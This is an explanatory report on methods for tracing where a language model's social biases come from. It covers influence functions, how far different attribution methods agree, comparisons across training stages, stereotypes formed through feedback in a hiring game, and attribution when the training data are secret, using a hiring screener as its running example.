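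If the auditor sets *φ* to Khan's score, the top-ranked training examples may be ones that made the screener stricter with everybody. A better choice is the difference between her scores with "chess club" and with "women's chess club". A training example that lowers both scores by 0.3 then has no influence on *φ*, while one that lowers only the second score ranks higher.

### Shortcuts for large models

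For a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian would have 49 quintillion entries. Kowal and colleagues use an approximation called EK-FAC, which works with much smaller matrices for each layer. A cruder method replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix and so compares the gradients directly. The theory behind the formula also assumes that training has settled at a minimum of a well-behaved loss, which is rarely true of language models.

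The highest-scoring examples also often share words with the output rather than its meaning. To avoid this, Kowal and colleagues let *φ* be the activity of a direction in the model's internal states, like the directions used for steering. A simplified version, which only measures how strongly each training example activates the direction, took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for a standard influence function.

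They checked the rankings by removing high-scoring examples and retraining. This substantially reduced the unwanted traits they were studying, sycophancy and a general "evilness". An auditor could try the same method with a gender direction. But half the examples in the original study's datasets were deliberately bad, such as harmful medical advice, and a bias spread thinly over ordinary hiring decisions would probably be harder to trace.

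### How well attribution methods agree

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods of scoring training examples. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from a separate model, or shared words. They fine-tuned seven base models on five datasets and used every method to score 1,000 documents for each combination of model and dataset.

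Methods from different families agreed poorly. The correlation between gradient and embedding rankings was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Between families, only pairings of word-overlap and embedding methods exceeded 65% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Within families, accuracy was often above 75%.

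Even that figure can overstate how well the methods agree, because the prediction step can reverse a ranking if doing so improves accuracy. An accuracy of 75% is therefore compatible with Kendall's *τ* of either 0.5 or −0.5. Rankings from plain gradients and from gradients adjusted by the Hessian predicted each other well but had a negligible average correlation, which suggests that they agreed for some outputs and ran in opposite directions for others. An auditor using the first method could then blame documents that the second ranks near the bottom.

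Agreement between the methods would not prove them right, and Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain any models to check. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) did retrain models in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, which studied methods that follow an example's effect through the recorded steps of training. To measure the true effect, they left the example out of one update, reran the rest of the training and recorded the change in the model's loss on a separate text.

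These methods usually assume a simple optimiser (the rule for turning gradients into new weights), but most current models use a more complicated one, AdamW. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and compared both versions with the results of retraining. The table gives some of the rank correlations.

| Model | Size of updates (learning rate) | Simple optimiser assumed | AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
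| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The correction helped in every case, but the estimates were good only when the updates were small. Errors also build up over later steps, so effects from early in training are harder to estimate. The largest relative improvement in the study, 500%, raised a correlation only from 0.015 to 0.090.

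Retraining from scratch is a stricter test. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on literary texts, removed the 20 to 100 passages that each attribution method ranked as most influential for a generated sentence, and trained again. Removing the passages chosen by their own method raised the model's loss on the sentence the most, but they ran this test on only four sentences.

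None of these experiments measured a difference between social groups. The closest study, by Coalson and colleagues and described by Matlin and colleagues, used influence functions to rank the documents that made a small model toxic. Dropping the top 10% of documents and retraining reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text.

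The document scores had mixed toxic passages with common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. Penalising about 2% of tokens during training instead reduced toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level. This is a success for attribution, although a model can become less toxic and still reject more women.

### Comparing stages of training

An auditor can ask at which training stage a bias appeared instead of which documents caused it. Steed and colleagues tested whether biases from pretraining pass into a fine-tuned classifier. They removed gender associations from RoBERTa's embeddings, added random noise to the embeddings, or skipped pretraining, then fine-tuned each version on the same data.

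For occupations, this made little difference. Even the classifier with no pretraining had nearly the same pattern of gaps as the pretrained one (correlation 0.93). After the gender associations were reduced, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one. For toxic comments, skipping pretraining or adding noise modestly reduced the typical bias but not the largest biases.

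A different intervention before fine-tuning can work better. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports that when a model was trained to be less biased on one task and then fine-tuned for another, some of the benefit carried over. Steed and colleagues consider this compatible with their results, since the method also relies on fine-tuning to overwrite what the model learned earlier. Both studies concern small classifiers. If the accounting firm only writes instructions for a chatbot, it has no fine-tuning data of its own to overwrite what the model learned.

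Current chatbots go through several training stages after pretraining. Researchers can study these stages in the OLMo models because the Allen Institute for AI releases versions from different points in training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 1B assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence in 59.1% of CrowS-Pairs items after fine-tuning on example answers, 59.9% after preference training, and 59.4% after 1,200 steps of training with rewards for correct answers. The later stages hardly affected the score. However, a small model's sentence probabilities are weak evidence about bias in hiring.

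*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten open models before and after all the stages that follow pretraining. Each model chose which of two applicants to call back, in 76 occupations, while the researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation date. The later stages shifted callback rates by 3.6 points against older applicants, and eight of the ten models shifted in that direction. Tests on versions of OLMo 3 saved between the stages showed that the change occurred during fine-tuning on example answers.

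The models also became more alike. The share of applicants rejected by every model rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, so an older applicant turned down by one firm's model would have less chance with another firm's.

Fine-tuning on example answers also improved the models' ability to match applicants' skills to the job more than any other stage did. Fine-tuning may therefore have introduced the age bias, or pretraining may have introduced it and fine-tuning made the models competent enough to act on it. A model that picks applicants almost at random will show little bias, whatever associations it has learned. The more competent models' choices may also reflect the fact that an older graduate with the same work history as a younger one has less experience than expected for their age.

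Researchers could separate these explanations by applying the same fine-tuning to base models with different pretraining, and different fine-tuning to the same base model. If the bias follows the base model, pretraining is the more likely source. Bone and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Itzhak and colleagues, which found that pretraining had the largest effect on cognitive biases, followed by fine-tuning.

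Training stages with the same name can also have different effects. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) traces a preference for harmless options, which is not a social bias, through two OLMo training sequences with the same stages. The preference rose sharply during preference training for an ordinary chatbot but never appeared in the sequence for a reasoning model. The first sequence used comparisons of chat answers and the second used comparisons of reasoning, so the data seem to have mattered more than the method.

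### Stereotypes learned from feedback

A bias need not come from training text. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models play a hiring game that psychologists designed for people. The model fills 40 vacancies in an invented city. For each one, it chooses among four applicants, one each from groups called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, and is then told whether the hire succeeded. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model isn't told this.

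Early luck can look like a difference between groups. If applicants from four groups each have a 90% chance of success and the model tries one from each group, there is a 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% chance that at least one fails. A model that then avoids the failed applicant's group will never collect the evidence that would correct its mistake.

The jobs fall into four classes, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. Wu and colleagues measured how far each group ended up in particular classes with

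stratification = 2 − average over groups of (−Σ *p* log₂ *p*)

where *p* is the share of a group's hires in each class. The score is 0 if every group is spread evenly over the classes and 2 if each group is confined to one class. A group with half its hires in each of two classes contributes 1.

Random hiring scored 0.25, because a group with only about ten hires is never spread perfectly evenly. People scored 0.84, and the leading models of 2025 averaged 1.39. OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83, and Claude Sonnet 4 without reasoning scored 1.79. Newer and larger models scored higher than their predecessors, although such models usually do better on BBQ.

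Wu and colleagues argue that the models formed these stereotypes during the game, because the same group got different jobs in different runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference between runs averaged 0.52 across the models. If each group were confined to one class of jobs, chosen at random for each run, the figure would be 0.75, since two runs would match a quarter of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 0.30 without reasoning, so its groups must often have ended up in the same jobs across runs. The prompt always listed the groups in the same order, and this order or the sound of the names may have influenced the model. Shuffling the order and the names would show how much of the pattern came from feedback.

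Changing the feedback provided better evidence that it matters. When Wu and colleagues lowered the chance of success to 10%, the models tried more groups and stratification fell. With a 90% success rate, a model loses nothing by continuing to hire from whichever group succeeded first, so the objective did not reward spreading the jobs across groups. Telling models to be fair helped somewhat. A bonus for variety, which shrank each time the model hired from the same group for the same kind of job, brought nearly all the models' stratification scores below the score for random hiring.

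The models' tendency to settle on an early success may come from training, but they did not learn from any document that Wekis make good janitors, so searching the training data for the origin of that association would be pointless. If the accounting firm gives its screener feedback on how each new hire performed, the auditor should also test the screener after months of that feedback and compare it with a copy that has no record of past hires.

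### When the training data are secret

Most of these methods require the training data, which the makers of commercial models rarely release. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what outsiders can do without access to the model. They trained a substitute on the same data and used its gradients in place of the original's. This worked reasonably well when the substitute had the same general architecture as the original, even at a different size. It failed when the architectures differed, even when they trained the substitute to imitate the original's answers.

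They assume throughout that the outsider has all the training data, but note that missing data is the more serious obstacle, because nobody can score a document they don't have. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. An auditor may learn from a summary that a model was trained on online forums, but cannot remove the forums and retrain it.

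Zhang and colleagues also found that scores from completely untrained models were somewhat informative. This reduces the compute needed for attribution, but it suggests that the scores partly reflect resemblance between texts rather than anything a particular model learned.

The accounting firm can at least investigate the data it supplied. It can run the provider's model with the same instructions but without the firm's fine-tuning, and repeat the test with the women's chess club. If the gap disappears, the firm can retrain the model repeatedly, leaving out a different branch's decisions each time. If the gap is still 2 points, the firm can change its instructions or choose another model, but only the provider can trace the bias further.
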